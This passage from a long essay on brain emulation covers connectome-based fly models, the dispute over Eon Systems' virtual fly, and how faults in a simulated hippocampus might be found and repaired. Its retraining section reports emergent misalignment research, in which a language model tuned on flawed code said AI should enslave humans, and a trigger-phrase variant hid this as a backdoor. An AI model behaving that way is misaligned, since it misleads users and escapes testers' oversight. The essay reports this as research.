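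Other tests were harder to pass by luck. Biologists had thought that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but in the model they suppressed feeding when sugar was weak and failed to stop it when sugar was strong. The same happened in live flies. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would barely activate a grooming neuron, even though it has 78 synapses onto that neuron. Recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons are responsible, and silencing them lets the signal through. When the paper appeared, nobody had tried silencing them in a fly, so this mechanism was still untested.

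A cell type named Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by quietening another inhibitory neuron. That neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also fails for another cell type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model doesn't include.

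### One connectome, three directions of motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connections come from reconstructions of small pieces of tissue, repeated across the eye. The model allows properties to differ between types but assumes that neurons of the same type share them. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a response time for each type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

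They found these numbers by training the network to work out how things were moving in film clips. They kept recordings of neurons out of the training so they could use them for testing. They trained 50 versions of the network with the same connectome and the same task, and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. A single network was less reliable, and even the one that performed the task best got two wrong.

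The differences between the 50 versions show what the connectome and the task had left open. In real flies, a motion detector called T4c responds to upward movement. The networks fell into three groups:

| What T4c responds to | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward movement, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward movement | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The networks that detected motion in the correct direction had the lowest error, but it was only about 0.4% lower than that of networks that detected the opposite direction. Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to two types of inhibitory neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, which feed into T4c. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming, but in the reversed networks they had swapped roles. A team that trained only one network could easily have ended up with a reversed motion detector and had no reason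 to suspect it from the task score.

They also investigated when the method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's pattern of connections, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of corresponding units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when each network had only 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. This is encouraging because real brains have sparse connections, and counting synapses gives some idea of their strength. But the copies used the right equations for their units, which brain modellers don't have for neurons.

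### The virtual fly of March 2026

Eon Systems used both fly models in its virtual fly. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats. Eon Systems has described where each part came from.

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Activity of the central brain | Connectome, run with the equations of Shiu and colleagues |
| Activity of the visual system | The trained model of Lappalainen and colleagues |
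| Choice of sensory neurons for taste and dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
| Choice of output neurons for turning, walking, grooming and feeding | A handful, out of more than 1,000 neurons that run from the brain to the body |
| Conversion of their activity into commands | Engineers at Eon, by hand |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints |
| Leg movements in walking | Existing controllers, slightly modified, trained to imitate real flies |

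The simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If the neuron for forward movement becomes active, the program sends the body a command to walk, and the trained controller moves the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The model lacks the nerve cord, which corresponds to part of the engine in a real fly. Eon also calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

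The 91% accuracy sometimes quoted for the virtual fly comes from tests of the earlier brain model, which had no body, so it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of that model's predictions in experiments, mostly about which neurons respond to a taste or trigger feeding, and 91% were consistent with the results. The figure is 84% without the test of 106 cell types, in which "no effect" was usually the right answer.

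The dispute began when Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies Foundation, a brain emulation organisation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the simulated body hides the brain's mistakes, because a controller already able to produce walking will turn a badly timed signal into a proper step. The foundation argued that a random signal or another animal's brain could make that body look equally lifelike, and that the surroundings were so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. It wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, and to give no extra credit for finding food.

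Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory built the visual model, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail for others to tell whether its connectome did better. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, partly agreed, telling the magazine that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its written account, Eon likewise warns readers not to take the fly as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

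The two sides hardly disagree about what Eon built. The critics object to the word "uploaded" and to the lack of a fairly simple experiment, which would have been to shuffle the connectome, run it with the same body, and see whether the fly still walks to the food.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint called *The digital sphinx*. They had used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to control the body of a fly.

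The fly's body sends sensory signals to the worm network, whose parameters stay fixed. An artificial network then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and adjusts the weights to earn more reward. It earned reward for matching the leg movements of real flies. After training, the fly walked realistically.

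The researchers' point was that the result is scientifically meaningless. Nobody would conclude from it that a worm's brain works like a fly's, so realistic walking can't be good evidence that a fly connectome in the same position works like a fly's brain. Behaviour supports a claim about a mechanism only to the extent that the behaviour would be less likely without that mechanism. A trained network between the brain and the legs may produce good walking whatever the brain does. A virtual fly may not even need a connectome to walk. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to copy real flies.

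The same doubt applies to serious attempts to train a connectome. For example, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller, which first learns to imitate an existing controller and then improves through reinforcement learning. Both the wiring and the training contribute to the resulting walking and flying, and a video of the fly cannot show how much each contributes.

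Scientists who reviewed the sphinx for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The preprint claims that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, but the researchers had not tried one. One reviewer pointed out that crawling in worms and walking in flies are both rhythmic, so the training might have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and used it. Steering by sight might be much harder to produce with a worm's circuits. Another reviewer asked how the researchers would have discovered that their model was useless if they had used a fly's brain instead and not known the answer beforehand.

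### An untrained fly that finds its food

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues supplied much of the missing comparison. They used a connectome of the brain and nerve cord with 172,433 neurons, kept every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had published, and trained nothing. Two fixed, hand-written rules connected the network to a virtual body.

In nine arenas with 32 odour sources in all, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached only 18% when its network was rewired at random, with the same body and rules. The rewiring preserved each neuron's number of connections and whether it excited or inhibited other neurons. Finding food in this setup is therefore evidence about the wiring, unlike walking in the sphinx.

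However, it is evidence about a rather small part of the task. One of the handwritten rules chooses which way to turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network's main contribution is a number that the rule multiplies the turn by. This number comes from the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, and was about 1.41 in the intact fly and 0.11 in the rewired fly. When Minnick and colleagues fixed it at 1.44 in a smaller arena, the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources, compared with 0.10 before, so a constant set by hand did most of what the measured wiring had done.

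The simulated fly also navigated well despite very unnatural activity in its mushroom body, the region where flies learn about odours. In a living fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the region's main cells, called Kenyon cells. In the simulated fly, 77% of the region's neurons were active as it walked. Testing only whether the simulated fly found the food would not have revealed this difference.

### Interventions that separate the rivals

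Minnick and colleagues exposed the difference by training simulated flies to avoid an odour. Real flies learn this when an unpleasant experience accompanies the odour and weakens the synapses of whichever Kenyon cells are active. The researchers imposed a similar rule, and after training none of 20 simulated flies approached the source. This looked like normal learning, but none of the 20 approached after the same training without the odour either. The Kenyon cells were firing whether or not an odour was present, so the flies had not learned to connect the odour with the experience.

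They traced the constant firing to one class of synapse and reduced its strength to 15% of the original value. After this change, the flies avoided the odour if it had been present during training, and all 20 approached it if it had not been. The original and modified models gave the same result in the ordinary training experiment, and differed only when the odour was absent during training.

More generally, researchers can keep several models that fit the data, simulate many possible experiments in each, and then perform in the animal the one for which the models' predictions differ most. In the visual system, for instance, recording whether Mi4 responds to brightening or dimming would separate the networks that detect upward motion correctly from those that register it as downward. Filming flies as they respond to moving scenes would provide the same information more slowly.

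Where neurons always fire together, an experimenter has to activate or silence some of them directly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining such experiments with the connectome to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. If the experimenter stimulates one neuron at random times and a second responds just afterwards, the response can't be due to a hidden third neuron that drives both. The connectome shows which effects are plausible. The paper's analysis also suggests that much of the fly's brain activity divides into small circuits with little influence on one another, which would make the effects easier to estimate.

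Silencing neurons one at a time can still be misleading. If a circuit outputs the larger of two units' signals, and both signals equal x, silencing either unit leaves the output at x, so each unit seems irrelevant. Silencing both reduces the output to zero. Minnick and colleagues found something similar when they silenced the 11 cell types behind the excessive firing, in which 68% of Kenyon cells were active. The effects of silencing each type alone would add up to a drop to 40%, but silencing all 11 together left only 3% active.

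The effect of stimulating a neuron also depends on activity in the rest of the brain. With no background activity, stimulating a steering neuron called DNa01 on the left made the simulated fly turn right, whereas a real fly turns left. When the researchers supplied some activity through the smell neurons, the simulated fly also turned left. This is probably because steering neurons work partly by reducing activity in the legs on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. A modeller who had tested DNa01 only in the silent network might have changed a connection that was already correct.

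Data from interventions can also help researchers choose between models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard trained networks with networks that have some features of real tissue, such as spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some of these features made the networks better at predicting what happens when light is used to disturb the activity of neurons, both in simulated data and in mice. Ordinary recordings might have given the researchers little reason to prefer either type of network.

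All these experiments need a living brain, so they can't be done on one that has been scanned by electron microscopy. Fly researchers can map one fly and silence the corresponding neuron in another, because every fly has the same cell types with nearly the same connections. This won't work for whatever is unique to an individual. If two models of a person's brain agree on everything in the recordings but differ in how they store a particular memory, no other person's brain can show which is right, and the person can't be tested after the scan. Any experiment that might settle the question has to be done before the scan, when the researchers may not yet know which models they will need to choose between.

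## Finding and repairing faults

A simulation built from a brain scan will probably have faults. According to the argument from opacity, nobody can reliably repair them without an explanation of how the simulated brain works.

Suppose engineers have simulated the hippocampus of a woman called Ana. People need this region, deep in the brain, to remember events. The simulation stores memories but often recalls the wrong ones. Ana once danced to a band at a wedding by a lake, and later attended a funeral at the same lake. If someone mentioned the lake and the music, Ana would have remembered the wedding, but the simulation recalls the funeral.

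A real hippocampus has millions of neurons, but three links are enough to show what might have gone wrong. Let *lake* and *music* each be 1 if the cue includes them and 0 if not, and suppose that the memory with more support wins:

support for the wedding = 2 × lake + 2 × music
support for the funeral = 3 × lake

In Ana's brain, the wedding wins by 4 to 3. Suppose the software that traced her wiring missed the link from the music to the wedding. The wedding then gets only 2 in the simulation, so the funeral wins. At first, the engineers don't know any of this.

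### Noticing that something is wrong

Randal Koene also used the hippocampus as an example when he explained why his views on emulation had shifted in an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021). Like the 2008 roadmap, he used to emphasise that builders need to know how the brain's basic mechanisms work but not everything about the brain. He now finds this a bit naive, because it assumes that they have collected the right data, converted it into parameters correctly and chosen the right kind of model. These assumptions all need testing. He argued that people need to understand fairly well how a human hippocampus works to test a model of one. They need to establish that the model behaves like a human hippocampus at all before they can ask whether it behaves like a particular person's.

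Koene is right that testers need to know a lot about healthy brains, but much of this knowledge doesn't explain how brains work. To notice Ana's fault, the engineers must know what she would have recalled without the fault, or at least how often healthy people confuse two events at the same place. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose amnesia without a theory of memory.

Some existing tests of hippocampal models work like this. Sáray, Rössert and colleagues (2021), in *HippoUnit*, describe automated tests for models of one type of neuron in the rat hippocampus. A public database held 131 models related to this cell type, and researchers had no simple way to compare them. The tests put a model neuron through the same procedure as a real one, such as an injection of current, and usually score each feature of its response as

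score = |model's value − average in real neurons| ÷ standard deviation in real neurons

In one set of recordings, for example, spikes lasted an average of 1.25 milliseconds, measured at half their height, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A model whose spikes lasted 1.47 milliseconds would score 2, because it was two standard deviations from the average. Researchers can run this test without knowing why spikes last as long as they do.

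Such tests need good reference data. In the same recordings, the brief dip in voltage after a spike averaged 1.7 millivolts, while online databases give values between 6.8 and 11.64. Sáray and colleagues suggest that the dip may have been measured differently, and a calcium sensor in some of the cells may also have affected it. A good model could fail a test because of such differences in the data. Every neuron in Ana's simulation could also pass despite her fault, which is in a link between neurons.

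Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also propose testing the network and the person. Tests of the network would measure how often and how regularly neurons fire, and how closely their firing is synchronized. Tests of the person would include standard psychological tasks, such as matching an abstract figure after a delay, and questions about personal memories. There is no agreed set of tests, and Linssen and Koene say even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation.

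They also point out that the scores should measure how similar the emulation is to the original. If someone had dyslexia, a faithful emulation of their brain should have it too. Likewise, if Ana used to confuse the two events, the funeral would be the right answer. A recording of her remembering the wedding could settle whether she did, but knowledge of healthy people can't.

Comparison with the original therefore provides some of what Koene wants from an understanding of the hippocampus, and it is more specific. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that builders use recordings both to fit a model's parameters and to check the result. If builders use the same recordings for both, a good match may only show that the fitting worked, so they need to set some aside for checking.

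Recordings also cover only a small part of what a person remembers. Suppose Ana has 10,000 memories and the engineers can check 200 of them, chosen at random. If 100 memories are faulty, the check has about a 13% chance of missing them all. If 10 are faulty, the chance is about 82%. Passing the check would be good evidence that most of her memories work, but weak evidence that all of them do.

Because no brain is fully understood, the Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene co-founded, is making artificial ones. Its paper *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a platform that generates virtual brain tissue whose wiring and function are known to the designers. Participants receive the kind of data that a microscope would produce from the tissue and try to reconstruct a working circuit. One practice example in Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* is a memory network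 that stores seven patterns of activity, each standing for a place in a maze. If a participant's reconstruction recalled the wrong place, the participant would receive a report of the error and a list of the changes that would make the wiring match the original.

A scanning and tracing method that often lost links in artificial tissue would probably lose them in Ana's brain too, so engineers could find this sort of fault before scanning her. The designers admit that they have to guess how real neurons represent information and that some of their guesses are almost certainly wrong, so a method could do well on artificial tissue and still miss something important in a real hippocampus. Carboncopies (2025) said in December that it was nearing the challenge's launch and that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

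Tests can have faults too. If the engineers converted the words "lake" and "music" into the wrong signals, Ana's simulation would give wrong answers even if its memory were perfect. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a precaution against a similar problem in tests of language models. Before adopting a test, people read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 responses to check that the test produces the behaviour they want to measure and that the model has not misunderstood the setup.

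The engineers can also miss a fault if they compare the simulation only with another simulation. They might build a simplified version to save computing power and find that it matches the detailed one perfectly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns that a simplified model can be faithful to a detailed simulation and still fail to reproduce signals from a real brain. If the detailed simulation of Ana's hippocampus lacks the link from the music to the wedding, a simplified version that matches it perfectly will recall the funeral, just as the detailed one does.

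### Locating the cause

Once the engineers know that recall is faulty, they could try the standard methods of neuroscience to find out why. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested such methods on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502. This 1970s computer chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as the chip's three behaviours.

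They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might have mistakenly concluded that certain transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

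Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, and removing it stops a game that uses that operation while starting up. The result would probably not apply to other games.

Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method that infers causes from which signals help predict others found some real connections between parts of the chip but missed some too. Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data and could repeat any experiment as often as they liked, but they still came nowhere near the account of the chip that an engineering student learns, in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

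The study is strong evidence that these methods can fail to explain a system even with unlimited data. It is weaker evidence about repair, because a list of what each removal does, which engineers call a fault dictionary, can be useful to someone who doesn't understand the system. Suppose one transistor in a working chip dies, and afterwards only Donkey Kong fails to start. A repairer with Jonas and Kording's results could rule out at least 3,125 of the 3,510 transistors, and with results for more games could narrow the search further. Each game either starts or doesn't, so twelve games have 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of failure, which in the best case would be enough to identify any single transistor.

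Making one requires a working system to damage, though, and Ana's engineers have never had a working simulation of her hippocampus. They can only remove parts from the faulty one, which may mislead them. If they silence the link from the lake to the funeral, the funeral gets no support, and the simulation recalls the wedding. They might conclude that this link caused the fault, but it is the same in Ana's brain. Without it, the simulation would recall the wedding whenever anyone mentioned the lake, whereas Ana would think of the funeral if nobody mentioned music.

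Researchers have found similar "localisation illusions" in language models, where an experiment wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Earlier work had picked out 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adjusting their activity made the model more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the 16 heads controlled truthfulness.

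Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best adjustment at each location. With these adjustments, changing the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did, but changing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each about as effective as the 16 chosen heads, although none of the five had stood out in the original search. The earlier contrast between chosen and random heads seems to have come mostly from a poor method of adjustment.

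Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap between where a fact seems to be stored and where it is easiest to change. They worked with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. To locate a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", they scrambled the model's internal representation of "Space Needle", which made it very unlikely to answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer came back:

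tracing effect = P(Seattle | scrambled, layers restored) − P(Seattle | scrambled)

A large tracing effect suggests that the layers where it occurs contain the fact. Hase and colleagues then changed the weights of single layers to make the model give a false answer, and found that this worked no better in layers with a large tracing effect. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to the sixth layer almost always worked, even for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

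The Transmitter argues that these findings should worry neuroscientists too, because they also infer what neurons do by stimulating or silencing them. For someone repairing a simulated brain, the findings suggest that locating a function is harder than it looks, but also that people can change what a network does without finding the part responsible. In Ana's case, strengthening the link from the lake to the wedding would make the simulation recall the wedding, even though the fault is in another link.

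If the fault is a copying error, the engineers may be able to find it without understanding recall. Linssen and Koene mention a map of a fruit fly larva's brain in which people checking by hand found signs of missed synapses. In a person, they say, such omissions could erase or distort memories. Ana's engineers still have the microscope images of her brain, so they could trace the hippocampus again with better software and compare the two versions. This would not help with faults that can't be seen in the images, such as an error in the equations for the neurons.

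### Repairing by retraining

Retraining needs examples of correct behaviour but no diagnosis, so Ana's engineers could try it with recordings of her recalling events. The table compares the repair that a better tracing would suggest with one that retraining might produce if the engineers had only the original cue. The first number in each pair is the support for the wedding, and the second is the support for the funeral.

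| Cue | Ana's brain | Faulty simulation | Music link restored | Lake link strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and music | Wedding (4–3) | Funeral (2–3) | Wedding (4–3) | Wedding (4–3) |
| Lake only | Funeral (2–3) | Funeral (2–3) | Funeral (2–3) | Wedding (4–3) |
| Music only | Wedding (2–0) | Nothing (0–0) | Wedding (2–0) | Nothing (0–0) |

Both repairs fix the error that the engineers noticed. Strengthening the link from the lake to the wedding also introduces a new error and fails to fix one they had not noticed. Retraining on examples of all three cues would rule out this repair, so in this case more examples can substitute for an explanation.

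Experiments on living animals also support the view that people can control neurons without being able to explain them. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a neural network to control neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their data, describes the procedure. The researchers recorded from three monkeys looking at pictures of objects. They then built a model that used the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to predict the response at each recording site. A program designed new images that the model predicted would make a chosen site unusually active. Many of these images made the real neurons more active than ordinary pictures did. The researchers also had some success in activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet.

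The same year, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a similar procedure, the inception loop, on neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. The neurons responded more strongly to the designed images than to control images. Many of the designed images were more complicated than the striped patches people expected from textbooks.

Later experiments have made this control more precise. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes sets of different images designed so that every image in a set should strongly excite the same mouse neuron. Randomly changed versions of the neuron's best image were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the designed images were, but produced only about 55% as much activity. The model used to design the images had therefore learned which changes mattered to the neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding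 in visual cortical neurons* extends the method to images that should minimize the activity of macaque neurons.

Researchers can even search for images that make a neuron fire more without a model of the neuron or a theory of what it is for. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a program showed macaques a batch of computer-generated images and scored each one by a single neuron's firing rate. It then used the scores to make a new batch, and repeated the process. Engineers could run the same kind of search on a simulated brain, probably much faster.

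*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such experiments as a way to control activity in one brain area and see what happens in another. This is impressive but some distance from repair, because an image affects a neuron while the animal is looking at it and is not meant to change how the neuron responds to everything else. The equivalent in Ana's simulation would be a specially designed cue that always brought back the wedding, which would be a useful workaround, but ordinary cues would still fail. The researchers also chose a target that was easy to define, such as more firing from one neuron. Ana's engineers would need to know what activity correct recall requires, for memories they may never have recorded.

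### Side effects of retraining

Retraining changes a network permanently, sometimes in ways its engineers did not intend. The best-known recent case is "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied flawed code without mentioning the flaws.

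Although the engineers had changed only one narrow habit, the retrained model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a chosen set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (in conflict with human interests or values), compared with none of the original model's.

Nobody could have predicted the broad misalignment from the code alone. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's code the same but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when it saw the phrase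 but seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved it.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. So retraining can also repair damage from earlier retraining, if somebody notices the damage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* likewise concerns failures that people have already described and can test for.

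Language models differ from brains, and nobody has shown that refitting a simulated hippocampus would have such broad effects. Betley and colleagues were also training their model to do something harmful, whereas Ana's engineers would be correcting a mistake. But a hippocampus stores many memories in overlapping groups of neurons, so strengthening one memory could easily affect others. The engineers can make this less likely by retraining on a wide range of her memories and changing as few connections as possible. Hase and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they edited facts in a model. They could check whether an edit had worked and whether it had altered the model's answers about related things, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris.

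Engineers can also keep a backup of a simulated brain and restore it if a repair goes wrong, which no surgeon can do with a living one. This makes trial and error much safer. Backups help less if the damage takes months to appear, because restoring one would erase everything the simulation had learned since.

### Faults that need an explanation

The table shows how several possible faults in Ana's simulation differ.

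| Fault | How engineers might notice it | Possible repair | Need for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracing software missed a synapse | Recall tests, or a second tracing | Restore the synapse | None |
| The simulation advances in steps that are too long, so neurons fire together artificially | Run it again with shorter steps | Use shorter steps | None |
| Synaptic strengths are wrong, but many recordings of recall exist | Compare recall with the recordings | Refit the strengths | Little, for memories like those recorded |
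| The model leaves out a chemical signal | Recall fails only in certain states, such as drowsiness | Add the signal | Considerable |
| Ana had a memory disorder, which the simulation reproduces | Compare her with healthy people | Change a faithful copy | Usually considerable |

Refitting may not be enough to repair a fault such as the missing chemical signal. Many neuroscientists think that acetylcholine, a chemical whose level changes with alertness, helps the hippocampus to favour storing new memories over recalling old ones. If the model left it out, and old memories intruded while new ones were forming, the engineers could adjust the synapses until recall was correct in every recording of Ana when she was alert. But those adjustments would compensate only for the acetylcholine level in those recordings, so recall might fail again when she was drowsy. More recordings could reveal the problem,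 but no fixed set of synapse strengths would solve it if the right strengths depended on her alertness. Someone would have to work out that a signal was missing and roughly what it did.

A memory disorder raises a different problem, because the simulation is doing what Ana's brain did. If the engineers had recordings of her from before she became ill, they could refit the simulation to those. Otherwise they would have no examples of Ana recalling things correctly, and they could not use what they know about other people to identify which of her memories the illness distorted. They could still test treatments on copies of the simulation, but if the fault involved many connections, they would need some idea of its cause to narrow the search.

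The premise that repair requires an explanation is therefore too strong. Engineers can fix copying errors by copying more carefully, and can refit behaviour when they have plenty of examples of it. They need an explanation when the model lacks something that no parameter setting can replace, or when the repair must work in situations nobody has recorded. Even then, they may only need to explain the faulty part, and tools for reading networks might help.

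A repair can pass every test and still leave the simulation different from the original brain. Suppose the engineers retrain Ana's simulation on examples of all three cues, and the link to the wedding ends up with a strength of 1 from the lake and 2.5 from the music. The simulation now gives the same answer as Ana to every cue in the table. But if the music is faint and counts for only three-quarters as much, the wedding scores 1 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 2.875, and the simulation recalls the funeral instead. In Ana's brain the wedding would have scored 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, and she would have recalled it. The simulation's memory works again, but it responds to some cues slightly differently than Ana's did.

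How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. The philosophical paper *Everything and More* separates whether a copy of someone's wiring would reproduce their psychological traits from whether it would be the same person, and notes that emulation could succeed for some purposes without preserving identity. A researcher studying memory might not care about small differences between the simulation and Ana, but Ana would care a good deal if she had hoped to live on as the simulation, because thousands of small repairs could leave it with a well-functioning hippocampus and rather different memories of her life.

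## Making a simulated brain larger or more capable

Language models are the most obvious counterexample to the argument's fourth premise, that enlarging a simulated brain requires explaining how it works. AI companies have made them thousands of times larger since 2018, although nobody could fully explain how the smaller ones worked.

### Growth by formula

Engineers plan this growth with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a network's error to its size and training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

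error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra error from having a finite network, and the third is the extra error from finite text. A, B, a and b are constants, and the exponents a and b determine how fast the extra error shrinks as N and D grow.

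Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the constants again:

error = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The table shows four cases, with each error converted back into a typical value of p in the last column.

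| Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total error | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 | 9.7% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 | 11.4% |

If the formula holds, no network trained on 20 billion tokens, however large, can match one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Engineers can work this out before building either network, and the formula includes nothing about what happens inside them.

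Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They applied this to a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In one of their three analyses, the fitting program stopped too early, and the resulting formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues redid the fit and got about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. The usual fitting procedure starts from 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the choice of those values is entirely heuristic.

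The models' abilities have grown too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw on tests of public models by the evaluation group METR and find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A scaling law predicts a model's error but not which abilities the model will have. When OpenAI published the errors of its successive models in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar errors, although the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from models that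 reason at length before answering, so size explains only part of the improvement.

Engineers could build larger neural networks without understanding how they work partly because they had a network layout and a training rule that work at almost any size. They also had a huge supply of text, which provides the right answer to every prediction. They usually trained each bigger network from random weights instead of enlarging a finished one. Someone enlarging the emulation of a particular person can't do that, because the old weights hold the person's memories. The person's brain was also formed by an embryo's development and decades of experience, which nobody knows how to repeat on a computer.

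### Bigger models of the mouse brain

A trained brain model is closer to a language model. Its builders have the training procedure and can retrain it from scratch as often as they like, so they could try to improve it the way developers improve language models.

Andreas Tolias's group and their collaborators tested this in *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026). They combined 323 recording sessions from the visual cortex of 73 mice, totalling more than 2.3 million neurons and 150 billion tokens, each a measurement of one neuron's activity. During training they hid parts of the data in 119 patterns, and the network had to fill in what was missing from the video, the mouse's behaviour or the activity of other neurons. They trained versions with 1 million to 300 million parameters, not counting the numbers that describe individual neurons.

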